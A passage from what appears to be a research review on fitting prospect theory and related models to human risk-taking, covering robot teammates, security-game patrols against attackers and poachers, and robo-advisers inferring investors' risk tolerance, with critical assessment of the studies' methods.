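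If people use the true probabilities, any utility exponent below about 0.97 makes the stable tower better. With an exponent of 0.88 and a β of 0.85, this model predicts that 84% of people choose it. Kwon and colleagues did not test a concave utility function.

CPT with the 1992 parameters wrongly predicts that most people choose the unstable tower, because it gives the 20% chance of success a decision weight of 0.26. It would predict the stable tower if the exponent were below about 0.81 or γ were above about 0.85, with the other parameter unchanged. The fitted model must therefore have used different values. The 1992 values come from gambles with stated odds and may not suit odds that people learn by watching.

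The significance tests don't settle the question either. The online study had 50 participants, but its reported test has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters that Kwon and colleagues drew from their fitting algorithm. The small p-value therefore appears to show that repeated fits give similar results, but not that the finding would hold for new people.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce, but reply that both models learned from the same amount of data. A more flexible model can still gain more from fitting the same data, and the researchers scored the models on the choices used to fit them, so the scores can't show whether the advantage holds on new choices. They also note that the robot must know the rewards and probabilities, and that the main studies involve a single decision.

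A smaller study in their appendix partly addresses these limits. Seventeen people each played two maze games with a two-minute time limit. They could see the reward on every square but didn't know which of two versions of the maze they were in. One version had a probability of 95% and the other 5%. The researchers fitted both models to each person's path through one maze and used them to predict that person's path through the other. CPT predicted the new paths better overall, and the difference was statistically significant.

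The maze choices also resemble CPT more closely than the tower choices do. Twelve of the 17 people gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 points on average. Fifteen took a safe route worth about 0.9 points instead of one that paid 1.6 but carried a 5% chance of losing 10, for an average of 1.1. A concave utility function can explain the caution about losing 10 points but not the gamble for 25. CPT with the 1992 parameters predicts both choices, mainly because it overweights the two 5% chances. These choices are the paper's best evidence for CPT, although they come from 17 people under time pressure and a single test maze.

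### Drivers, shoppers and pairs of people

*Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) applies CPT to more natural behaviour, using it to predict how drivers merge at a roundabout. On real driving data, the CPT model did better than a fixed rule based on the time left before a collision, and about as well as a neural network trained on much more data. The comparison did not include an expected-utility model, so it does not show that the CPT distortions were responsible for these results.

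In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), Suresh, Taylor and colleagues compared CPT with expected risk and with CVaR, the average over the worst cases. They asked 82 people, mostly engineering students, to imagine shopping for a grocery delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of nine trials, participants chose between three routes through a shop. The quickest took 5 minutes but passed the most sick people, while the safest took 20 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices deviated from the models' predictions by an average of 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for CVaR and 0.2 for CPT.

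Suresh and colleagues defined three patterns of choice: following expected risk, avoiding risk and being insensitive to risk. They scored expected risk on the first pattern alone, CVaR on whichever of the first two fitted a person better, and CPT on the best of all three. This guaranteed that CPT would score at least as well as the other two models, even if people had chosen at random. The risk-insensitive pattern, which only CPT could use, had an average deviation of about 0.3, no better than the risk-averse pattern.

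People's answers to a standard questionnaire about risk-taking did not correlate significantly with the routes they chose. On this evidence, robot designers can't substitute a short survey for observing people's choices.

In traffic, a driver also has to guess what other drivers will do. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) models two people who must leave a room through different doors without colliding. Each has a CPT attitude to risk and reasons about the other only to a limited depth. The aim is to recover their rewards, depth of reasoning and risk parameters from demonstrations. Each person's expectations about the other add another possible explanation for their behaviour, since someone who waits at a door may fear a collision or may expect the other person to push ahead.

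### Partners with an unknown attitude to risk

A robot that fits one CPT model to everyone will be wrong about many individuals. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, developed a framework for an agent that adapts to a partner whose risk attitude it doesn't know. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to reason about what others think and want.)

In the cup task, a robot can learn about its partner's risk attitude by watching her build. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to her being cautious, building the stable tower 84% of the time, or bold, building it 30% of the time. After she builds three stable towers, the probability that she is cautious rises to about 96% by Bayes' rule. A robot that assumes she is risk-neutral can't learn this, however many towers it sees.

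With simulated partners, the adaptive agent coordinated better than one that assumed its partner was rational. The team performed better and acted more in line with the partner's attitude to risk. Smith and Zhang say their results suggest the agent would also succeed with real people, but they have not tested this.

They did run a related study with people, summarised in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. It asks what happens when the robot gets its partner's risk attitude wrong. To train the robots, they changed Q-learning to

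Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [CPT(r + d · V(s′)) − Q(s, a)].

Here V(s′) is the value of the next state, and CPT(…) is the CPT value of the gamble over all possible next states. Unlike Ratliff and Mazumdar's update, this one can capture probability weighting with more than two outcomes, but it requires the probabilities of the next states. Smith and Zhang trained two robots without human data, one for a range of risk-averse partners and the other for a range of risk-seeking ones.

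The analysis covered 38 people, who each played seven games in which they and a robot pursued a target together. In half the conditions the robot had the right expectations of the person, and in the other half it had the wrong ones. When the robot was wrong, teams earned less, completed fewer tasks and took longer. People also trusted the robot less, and their trust declined over time. Teams with a risk-averse person took more risks than when the robot was right, while teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer.

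Smith and Zhang created the two attitudes by telling some people to expect a high chance of a large penalty and others a low chance of a small one. These messages change what people believe about the game, so even a risk-neutral player would be more careful after hearing the first one. Smith and Zhang also excluded eight people who did not respond to the instructions as intended. The study therefore shows that misjudging a partner's caution leads to worse outcomes, whatever causes that caution, but not that CPT describes the partner. No robot in the study assumed risk neutrality, so the results can't show whether a wrong CPT model is worse than the Boltzmann model. Smith and Zhang conclude that robots should plan for the possibility that they have misread their partner.

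### Prospect-theory players against AI agents

When the two sides compete, a misreading can also give one of them an advantage. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated games between AI agents that maximise expected reward and artificial humans with the 1992 CPT parameters. Some of these humans knew the payoffs and others had to learn them. Each one's reference point depended on its own recent payoffs, its expectations or its opponent's recent payoffs.

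In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs ended up defecting. CPT also predicts this, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does, and no increasing value function can reverse that ranking. There were two exceptions, neither involving an AI agent. A learning human who compared herself with her opponent cooperated about 10% of the time, which Waldner and colleagues could not explain. Two learning humans who remembered the last two rounds also departed from mutual defection.

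CPT matters more in games where players have to be unpredictable. In one such game, the first player earns 4 points if both choose option A and 1 point if both choose option B, while the second player earns 1 point whenever their choices differ. If both maximise expected points, the second player chooses A 20% of the time, which leaves the first player indifferent between the options. Waldner and colleagues cite Leclerc's calculation that this falls to about 5% when the players follow prospect theory. An AI agent that assumed a risk-neutral opponent would therefore choose A too often. Leclerc's figure is theoretical, and Waldner and colleagues offer their model as a framework for analysis, not as a prediction of how people will play.

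## How well do behavioural models predict human attackers in security games?

An AI agent competing with a person can exploit an accurate model of that person's choices. Researchers have tested this idea on thousands of choices in security games, where a defender who mispredicts the attacker leaves the wrong target unguarded.

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a random patrol that guards each target with some probability. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but doesn't know where the guards will be on the day, and picks one target. He gains a reward and the defender suffers a loss if the target is unguarded, and he incurs a penalty if it is guarded. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports that Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff with such a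 game in 2007, and that the US Federal Air Marshals followed in 2009. The airport's algorithm, DOBSS, assumes that attackers maximise expected value without error.

### One guard and two gates

Suppose a defender has one guard and two gates. An attacker gains 8 points at gate A or 2 at gate B if the guard is at the other gate, and loses 4 if caught. The defender loses 6 points if an attack on A succeeds and 9 if an attack on B succeeds, but loses nothing if she catches the attacker.

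If the guard spends a share x of the time at gate A, attacking A is worth 8 − 12x to a risk-neutral attacker, and attacking B is worth 6x − 4. The two are equal when x is two thirds. If the defender guards A just under two thirds of the time, A becomes slightly the better choice for the attacker, and the defender expects to lose about 2 points. But an attacker who makes mistakes will choose B almost half the time, and the defender loses an average of 6 points in each of those attacks.

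Logit quantal response, the usual model of such mistakes, is the Boltzmann model applied to each target's expected value to the attacker. Papers on security games write λ for β. The table shows the best patrol under each of several assumptions, and how much the defender would lose by using it against a noisy attacker with β = 0.55. For probability weighting, it uses the 1992 formula with γ = 0.64 for both gains and losses.

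| Assumed attacker | Guard's time at A | Loss the defender expects | Loss against the noisy attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Weights probabilities | 75% | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Weights probabilities and has the 1992 value function | 64% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Noisy | 53% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Might choose either gate | 40% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

An attacker who weights probabilities underweights the 67% chance of meeting the guard at A, so the defender has to guard A more often. Loss aversion has the opposite effect and is slightly stronger. Noise requires a larger change, because the defender has to protect B even though it is the worse choice for the attacker.

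### Anchoring and near-best choices

Pita and colleagues designed an algorithm called COBRA for attackers who anchor on equal probabilities. If the true coverage of a target is x, the attacker perceives

x′ = α · (equal share) + (1 − α) · x.

With three guards and eight doors, the equal share is 37.5%. At α = 0.37, a door with a guard 60% of the time seems to the attacker to have one 52% of the time. COBRA also assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose value is within ε of the best, and it assigns guards based on whichever of these choices would hurt the defender most. With ε = 2.5 and no anchoring, the guard would be at gate A 53% of the time, the same as in the noisy model.

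The researchers tested COBRA on 178 engineering students, who tried to steal treasure from behind eight doors guarded by three pirates. The students started with 8 dollars and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Before choosing a door, they saw zero, five or 20 patrols, or the exact probability that each door was guarded. When students saw the exact probabilities in one of the four sets of payoffs, the defender averaged −2.19 points with DOBSS and −0.33 with a version of COBRA. The predicted average for DOBSS was 0.39 points, but only 12.5% of students chose a door that was at least that good for the defender.

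DOBSS did significantly better than every alternative, including COBRA, with another set of payoffs and when students could see the exact probabilities. COBRA overtook it (−1.35 against −1.5) only after the researchers tried a new value of α on 40 more students.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about anchoring. When students saw no patrols, full anchoring (α = 1) gave the best results with all four sets of payoffs, but someone who knows nothing about the patrols has no reason to expect anything but equal probabilities. When students saw the exact probabilities, α should have been zero, yet intermediate values worked best with three of the four sets. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about complicated patrols. They recommend choosing α by how evenly the resulting patrol spreads the guards, which makes α a design setting rather than a measure of what attackers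 believe.

### Prospect theory against quantal response

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) extended a 2011 study that brought prospect theory and quantal response into these games. Its prospect-theory attacker always picks the target with the highest value under cumulative prospect theory, using one weighting function for both gains and losses. The researchers fitted the models to the choices of 80 online workers, who each played 35 games with eight gates and three guards. They then tested ten patrols on each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 new workers per game. Workers received 50 cents plus one cent per point.

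Patrols based on quantal response with β = 0.55 earned the defender significantly more than DOBSS in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and significantly more than COBRA in five. They did better than the prospect-theory patrols based on published parameters in all seven. Prospect theory correctly predicted workers' choice of gate 29% of the time, compared with 33% for perfect rationality.

This test was unfair to prospect theory because the prospect-theory attacker never makes mistakes. Quantal response also predicts the right gate only 33% of the time, since its most likely gate is always the one with the highest expected value. Its advantage came from spreading the remaining probability over the other gates. When Yang and colleagues let the prospect-theory attacker choose any gate within 2.5 of the best, the patrol based on published parameters did about as well as quantal response for three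 of the seven sets. They did not test CPT values inside the Boltzmann formula, which would have separated the effect of the values from the effect of the noise.

The fitted parameters were also unusual, with an exponent of 1.0 for gains and 0.6 for losses, and a λ of 2.2. With these values, a one-point loss weighs 2.2 times as much as a one-point gain, but a loss of about seven points weighs the same as an equal gain. The search maximised the number of gates predicted correctly, a coarse measure on which many parameter values can score almost equally well. On new games, the fitted values predicted no better than the published ones.

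### What people chose when expected values were equal

Yang and colleagues also published the share of workers who chose each gate, which is better evidence about risk attitudes than the comparison of patrols. In one game, the DOBSS patrol made every gate worth about 1.65 points to the attacker, so quantal response with β = 0.55 predicts that 12 to 13% of people choose each gate. The CPT values below use the published parameters, with γ = 0.64.

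| Gate | Chance of a guard | Reward | Penalty | CPT value | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7% | 2 | −3 | 0.6 | 36% |
| 6 | 59% | 7 | −2 | 0.1 | 23% |
| 1 | 49% | 10 | −7 | −2.0 | 17% |
| 3 | 15% | 3 | −6 | −0.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 53% | 8 | −4 | −0.8 | 6% |
| 5 | 44% | 6 | −4 | −0.8 | 5% |
| 7 | 37% | 8 | −9 | −2.5 | 5% |
| 4 | 36% | 7 | −8 | −2.2 | 1% |

CPT correctly predicts the two most popular gates, which have the smallest penalties, but it ranks gate 1 sixth. That gate had the largest reward and was the third most popular. The same error affected the patrol based on CPT, which guarded gate 1 only 39% of the time on the assumption that the 7-point penalty would deter attackers. In fact, 23% of workers attacked it. The 1992 parameters seem to overstate how much these workers minded losing a few cents.

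Another game produced a result that neither expected utility nor CPT can explain. Two gates never had a guard, so each offered a certain gain of one point. The listed penalty was 3 points at one gate and 10 at the other, but it could never occur. Even so, 27% of workers chose the gate with the smaller penalty and 8% chose the other. Both theories give an impossible outcome no weight, so people may have been reacting to the numbers on the screen without combining them into an expected value.

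### Adding up the features instead

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, built a model on that idea. Subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces expected value with a weighted sum:

U = w₁ · coverage + w₂ · reward + w₃ · penalty.

The researchers estimated SUQR's weights from 33 people who played ten games. The weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, with the noise parameter fixed at 1. With these weights, an extra 10 percentage points of coverage deters an attacker as much as losing 2.7 points of reward, however much is at stake. SUQR also predicts that about 2.9 times as many people will choose the unguarded gate with the smaller penalty as will choose the other unguarded gate. The actual ratio was 3.4.

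The model's predictions were consistent with people's choices for 51% of 100 new sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Its estimated weights show no sign of loss aversion. At the average coverage of 37.5%, a risk-neutral attacker should weight a point of penalty about 0.6 times as heavily as a point of reward. A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 would raise that ratio above 1, but the estimated ratio is 0.4.

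SUQR was also compared with MATCH, a method that doesn't model the attacker's mistakes. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, describes MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss from it. MATCH had already beaten ordinary quantal response on more than 100 sets of payoffs. The table shows how patrols based on SUQR compared with MATCH on 22 sets.

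| Attackers | SUQR significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose more rationally than the online workers (under ordinary quantal response, the estimated β was 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers), but SUQR still did better than DOBSS against them on all 22 payoff sets. SUQR's lead over MATCH is less secure, because when Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the SUQR utility and tuned its multiple, SUQR was significantly better on five sets and worse on three. They also chose payoffs for which the methods recommended different patrols,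 which exaggerates how often the choice of method matters.

### Attackers who return

Poachers and illegal fishers attack repeatedly, so both the defender and the attackers can learn from each round. Kar, Fang and colleagues studied this in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), using a game in which online workers placed snares for hippopotamuses in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger. The same people played five rounds over about two weeks, and about 38 people in each condition completed all five.

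After the first round, SUQR's fitted weights were positive for ranger coverage and negative for reward, which absurdly implied that poachers were looking for rangers and avoiding animals. Kar and colleagues prove that if the weight on coverage is positive, the defender's best patrol is completely predictable and leaves some cells permanently open to poachers.

They fixed this by replacing the coverage probability p with

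f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

When γ is above 1, the curve lowers small probabilities and raises large ones, the opposite of what the 1992 formula does. In one fit, with δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, a 25% chance of meeting a ranger counted as 17% and a 75% chance as 87%. The 1992 formula with γ = 0.61 gives 29% and 57% for the same two chances. Kar and colleagues conclude that their results contradict prospect theory. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports weighting that conflicts with prospect theory, though its best predictions came from combining prospect theory with SUQR.

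The curve may not describe how people perceive probabilities. In CPT, a decision weight multiplies the value of an outcome, but here f(p) is one term in a sum, so it describes how strongly rangers deter poachers. The first patrol also guarded against the worst case by putting more rangers where there were more animals. Ranger coverage and animal density were so closely linked that the effect of one could easily have been attributed to the other. That would explain the reversed signs and could also have affected the shape of the curve.

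The full model, SHARP, also accounts for past results. On average, 75% of people who had succeeded attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. SHARP gives each type of cell an attractiveness score A, equal to its successes minus its failures, divided by the total number of attacks and averaged over the rounds. It then multiplies the terms for animals and penalty by 1 + dA, and those for rangers and distance by 1 − dA. The factor d rises from 0.25 after the first round to 1 after the fourth, so early results count for less. In an example from the paper, a cell where every attack succeeded in the first round becomes about three times as likely to be attacked, relative to the others.

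SHARP gave the defender significantly better results than the other models in every round. The difference was largest in the second round, when the models had little data. With one arrangement of animals, the defender averaged −5.26 with SUQR plus probability weighting, −0.18 with a patrol that guarded against the worst case, and −0.10 with SHARP. So nearly all of SHARP's advantage in that round came from avoiding a bad patrol. The experiment does not show that probability weighting helped, because every behavioural model in the comparison included it.

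### From games to poaching data

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which predicts poaching and plans ranger patrols, originally used a version of SUQR with separate weights for each attack. In Kar and colleagues' experiments, that version performed worst on the first two park layouts, even with probability weighting added. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the behavioural approach was also "only partially successful" on field data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, and its developers turned to more flexible machine learning.

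Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, describe one such system, which uses Gaussian processes to predict from historical records where poaching is likely and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. They evaluated it on data from two parks in Uganda and a wildlife sanctuary in Cambodia, as part of a plan to bring PAWS to 800 parks. As of 2020, PAWS still used game theory to plan patrols, but its predictions no longer depended on a theory of how poachers weigh risks. Quantal response still appears in theoretical work on security games, including *Beyond Best Response* (2026), which concerns defenders who have the wrong model of the attacker.

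### Good predictions without the right reward

PAWS could drop its psychological model of attackers because a defender only needs to know where attacks will happen. A reward learner must also correctly separate what people want from how they choose, and a model can predict behaviour well without doing this.

Gate A, for example, is worth 8 − 12x to a risk-neutral attacker for whom capture is as bad as losing 4 points, where x is the probability that the gate is guarded. It is worth the same to an attacker for whom capture is as bad as losing 1.6 points, but who thinks the guard is there 25% more often than he is. As long as the true coverage stays below 80%, the two attackers respond identically to every patrol, so the defender can use either description. She needs to know which is right only if she changes something other than the patrols. If she published the true patrol probabilities,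 for instance, the first attacker would behave as before, while the second would find the gate more tempting.

SUQR makes it even harder to separate what attackers want from how reliably they choose, because its weights combine the two. When Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated the weights for the intelligence experts, all three were larger than those of the online workers. The experts may have cared more about every feature or just made fewer mistakes.

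Most of these experiments avoid having to infer rewards by telling participants the payoffs and assuming that they want points. Kar and colleagues note that research on repeated games either assumes known payoffs and learns the attacker's behaviour, or assumes a perfectly rational attacker and learns the payoffs. Reward inference usually requires learning both the payoffs and the behaviour. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies how to infer payoffs when the attacker is not perfectly rational.

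We can infer how much a noisy attacker prefers one gate to another from how often he picks each, but only if we know β. Yang and colleagues estimated β at 0.55 from online workers and at 0.76 from the earlier experiment with students. If an attacker picks gate A 84% of the time, A is worth about 3 points more to him than B if β is 0.55, but only 2.2 points more if β is 0.76.

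## Can an investor's risk tolerance be learned from portfolio choices?

Portfolios are a natural source of evidence about risk attitudes because investors choose them with their own money and the outcomes have a known scale. Robo-advisers, online services that invest clients' money automatically, also need to know how much risk each client will accept. The usual way to infer this from a portfolio is inverse optimisation. The learner assumes that the portfolio is the solution to a problem in which only the investor's risk aversion is unknown, then finds the value that makes the observed holdings optimal.

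The problem is usually Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model. Suppose an investor puts a share w of her savings in stocks and the rest in a safe asset. She expects stocks to earn a premium of m over the safe asset, with a variance of σ², and she maximises

w · m − (A/2) · w² · σ²,

where A is her risk aversion. Putting slightly more in stocks adds m to her expected return and A · w · σ² to the penalty for risk. At the best share the two are equal, so

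A = m / (w · σ²).

If the premium is 5%, the volatility (σ) is 20% and she holds 60% of her savings in stocks, her risk aversion A is 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.04), or about 2.1. Her risk tolerance is the reciprocal, about 0.48.

### Optimism that looks like tolerance

This formula uses the premium the investor expects, which the learner doesn't observe. If she expects 7%, the same 60% share implies a risk aversion of about 2.9, so a learner that assumes she expects 5% overestimates her risk tolerance by 40%. Overconfidence in her forecast has a larger effect, because it lowers the volatility she expects, and the formula squares volatility. The table shows the risk aversion that a 60% share implies under four sets of beliefs, and the share each investor would hold if she knew that the premium was 5% and the volatility 20%.

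| Premium she expects | Volatility she expects | Her risk aversion | Share with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2.1 | 60% |
| 7% | 20% | 2.9 | 43% |
| 5% | 15% | 3.7 | 34% |
| 7% | 15% | 5.2 | 24% |

An adviser that infers 2.1 for all four investors will keep them all at 60%. It will appear to respect the last three investors' risk tolerance while preserving the effect of their overconfidence.

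Watching an investor for longer doesn't solve this, because people's optimism lasts. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2025), in *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, review surveys of investors, including a long-running survey of Vanguard clients. They report that individuals tend to stay optimistic or pessimistic, and that demographic characteristics explain only 2 to 7% of these lasting differences. An adviser therefore can't use a client's age and wealth to correct for optimism.

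### Learning from a series of portfolios

Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, extended the calculation to hundreds of assets and to tolerance that changes over time. Their unknown is the risk tolerance r. With many assets and no short selling, a portfolio is optimal for a given r if moving money between assets cannot improve the balance of risk and return. After each new portfolio, the learner picks the r that minimises

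½ · (r − previous estimate)² + (k/√t) · (distance from the observed portfolio to the optimal one for r)²,

where t counts the portfolios seen so far and k sets the speed of learning. The first term keeps the estimate steady and the second pulls it towards the latest holdings. In the one-asset example, suppose the investor raises her share from 60 to 80% at the 400th observation. Even with k = 100, the lowest value that Yu and colleagues tried, the estimate moves 94% of the way to the new tolerance. The method therefore treats nearly every change in a portfolio as a change in attitude, and hardly any of it as a mistake.

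When Yu and colleagues generated portfolios from known tolerances, the method recovered them almost exactly, which confirms that the algorithm works if investors follow the model. They then applied it to portfolios built by a reinforcement learning system given target returns of 10, 20 or 30% a year. Higher targets generally produced higher estimates of tolerance. Around the market crash of March 2020, however, three of the nine estimates changed sharply although the targets had not. The same target can imply a different tolerance when market conditions change. For example, if volatility rises from 20 to 30% and an investor keeps 60% in stocks to reach the same return, her inferred tolerance rises from 0.48 to 1.08.

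The last test used the quarterly holdings of seven mutual funds. Yu and colleagues ranked the funds by estimated risk tolerance, and the order was close to a ranking by beta, a standard measure of how strongly a fund moves with the market. This shows that the estimate reflects a portfolio's risk, but not that it measures anyone's attitude to risk. Two of the funds track the S&P 500 index, so their managers hold the same shares whatever they think about risk, yet the estimates for these funds ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 over time. Actively managed funds are not ideal subjects either, since *International Portfolio Choice with Frictions* (Bacchetta, Tiche and Van Wincoop) finds that significant frictions affect how US mutual funds allocate money between countries.

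Inverse optimisation can misestimate investors' preferences even when they follow the assumed model. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, simulated investors who chose among ten assets 100 times, with risk aversion between 1 and 10. Some also faced trading costs or disliked carbon-intensive companies. The estimates of risk aversion were 4.3 too high on average, and the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Cha and colleagues describe trading costs as highly identifiable, but their estimates of these costs were 0.26 too low on average, with true values between 0 and 0.5. Costs that large also discourage trading, and an investor who seldom trades reveals little about her risk aversion.

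### An adviser that decides when to ask

A robo-adviser can ask a client to choose a portfolio instead of relying only on the choices it happens to see. In *Robo-advising*, Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019) designed one that can either invest for the client or ask her to choose. They value the time each decision takes her at 0.08% of her savings, which is about an hour's pay for a client with an average account of 37,500 dollars.

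The client may have a different risk aversion in each state of the market, such as low, medium or high volatility. In each state, the adviser asks for a fixed number of choices, calculates the risk aversion that each one implies, and averages the results. After that it invests without asking. Alsabah and colleagues assume that the client makes mistakes but is right on average, and that she and the adviser use the same distribution of returns.

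They prove that, with high probability, this adviser comes within any chosen margin of one that knew the client's attitude from the start, except during a limited number of periods. That number grows with the square of the planning horizon and in proportion to the total number of questions. To pick the right risk aversion from a list with probability 1 − δ, the adviser needs at most

1 + 4s² / (δ · g²)

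choices in each state, where s² is the variance of the client's mistakes and g is the gap between neighbouring values on the list. This guarantee is very loose. With the settings of their own simulation, a client in the middle of the range would have to make about 24,800 choices in each state for 95% confidence, or over 2,000 years of monthly decisions.

In the simulation, five choices per state were enough for the adviser to come close to the ideal within two years. It didn't need an exact estimate of risk aversion, because portfolios near the best one are almost as good. After five choices in the medium-volatility market, a typical error would cost that client less than 0.005% of her savings a month, far less than another question would.

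The adviser also did better than simulated clients who invested alone, even when choosing cost them nothing, because averaging removed their mistakes. But if a client is consistently optimistic, expecting a premium of 7% when the adviser assumes 5%, the adviser will infer a risk aversion of 2.1 instead of 2.9, no matter how many choices it averages. Alsabah and colleagues say their analysis extends easily to clients who are wrong on average, but the adviser would then have to know the size of the error.

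### Are portfolios better than questionnaires?

Most robo-advisers use questionnaires to assess risk tolerance. Alsabah and colleagues report that Wealthfront, for example, asks clients how they would react to a market decline and whether they care more about gains or losses. They cite an experiment in which Yook and Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. They also cite Holt and Laury's finding that people tolerate more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones.

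Those are good reasons to distrust questionnaires, but they don't show that inferred tolerance is more accurate. Yu and colleagues used funds and artificial portfolios, and Alsabah and colleagues used simulated clients, so neither study compared the two methods on real people. Questions can also state the odds, as Cheng and colleagues' questions do, so that the client's opinion of the stock market doesn't affect her answers.

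An adviser could also ask clients what return they expect and put the answer into the formula, but such answers are noisy. The Vanguard survey measures expected one-year returns in two ways, by asking for a single figure and for the probabilities of different returns. Giglio and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.5 between the two. If a client's answers implied a premium of 5% by one measure and 7% by the other, the formula would give a risk aversion of 2.1 from the first and 2.9 from the second.

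### Inertia, defaults and loss aversion

Many investors have not recently chosen their portfolios. If an investor starts with 60% in stocks and makes no trades, and stocks rise by 50% while the safe asset stays flat, her stock share rises to 69%. Her inferred risk aversion then falls from 2.1 to 1.8, although she has made no decision.

The problem is greatest for people who own no stocks. In the mean-variance model, anyone who expects a positive premium should hold some stocks, so a share of zero implies infinite risk aversion. Loss aversion is another possible explanation. If stocks have equal chances of beating the safe asset by 25% or trailing it by 15%, the premium is 5% and the volatility is 20%. An investor with the 1992 CPT parameters who judges each year's result against the safe return would then hold no stocks.

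A third possibility is that she never got round to changing the fund her employer chose for her. Choukhmane and de Silva (2024), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, tested this with American workplace retirement accounts (401(k) plans), where the default fund varies. People who dislike stocks should move out of a default fund that contains them, whereas inertia would tend to keep people in whichever fund they start with. From the active choices people made under different defaults, Choukhmane and de Silva conclude that 94% would prefer to hold stocks if there were no obstacles. They estimate a risk aversion of 2.5 and a cost of $160 for changing a portfolio, and attribute low stock ownership in these accounts to such frictions rather than to loss aversion.

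A cost of 160 dollars can exceed a small saver's first-year gain from holding stocks. With the 5% premium and 20% volatility used above, an investor with a risk aversion of 2.5 would gain the equivalent of a sure 1.25% a year by moving from no stocks to her ideal share of 50%. If she has less than 12,800 dollars in savings, that gain is worth less than 160 dollars in the first year.

This is evidence against loss aversion of the size estimated in 1992, at least for people who judge their savings every year against a safe return. It doesn't rule out milder loss aversion or a different reference point. Some commercial advisers assume loss aversion instead of measuring it. According to Alsabah and colleagues, one method used by Schwab, a large American broker, gives a loss twice the weight of an equal gain. The inverse methods of Yu and colleagues and of Cha and colleagues don't estimate loss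 aversion. A single observation of the share of a portfolio held in stocks would not be enough to estimate both λ and A.

### Using fees to separate beliefs from risk aversion

A fee of one percentage point lowers an investor's expected return by one point, whatever she thinks of the market, so her response to it can reveal her risk aversion. By the one-asset formula, an investor with a risk aversion of 2.1 would cut her share by 12 points, and one with a risk aversion of 2.9 would cut hers by 8.6 points. Once the learner knows her risk aversion, it can calculate the premium she expected from the share she held.

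Egan, MacKay and Yang (2021), in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?*, applied this idea to about 70,000 401(k) plans from 2009 to 2019. They predicted each fund's fee from what the same company charged for other types of fund, because a company might charge more for a fund that investors are optimistic about. They estimated average risk aversion at between 3.6 and 5.2, and found that differences in beliefs explained twice as much of the variation in holdings as differences in risk aversion.

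For example, in 2019 employees of the truck maker Rivian and the sweet maker Jelly Belly had similar estimated risk aversion, at 3.5 and 3.3. But Rivian's employees expected a return of 8.09% from a fund of large American companies, while Jelly Belly's expected 4.45%. A learner that ignores beliefs can also misjudge which investors are more risk averse. More educated investors hold more stocks, so such a learner would infer that they are more tolerant of risk. Egan and colleagues estimate that they are more risk averse, but also more optimistic.

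These estimates describe the average investor in each plan, and they assume that investors agree on how risky each fund is and notice fees. Investors who don't adjust their holdings because they ignore fees will look more risk averse than they are. Consistent with this, Egan and colleagues found that investors in existing plans appeared 25% more risk averse than those in new plans, where people had to make an active choice.

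Survey data point to the same problem. Giglio and colleagues report that investors who expect stock returns to be one percentage point higher hold only 0.65 to 1.1 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks, compared with 4.25 points in a standard model without frictions. A learner that took the 1.1 figure at face value would infer a risk aversion of about 23 from the one-asset formula.

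### Does tolerance move with the market?

Alsabah and colleagues let risk aversion depend on the state of the market because investors tend to take more risk after good returns. Part of this increase in risk-taking may come from a real change in attitude. *How return and risk experiences shape investor beliefs and preferences*, which matches brokerage records with monthly surveys, reports that higher past returns raise investors' stated risk tolerance. It also reports that investors then expect higher returns and see investments as less risky. All three changes would increase the share held in stocks.

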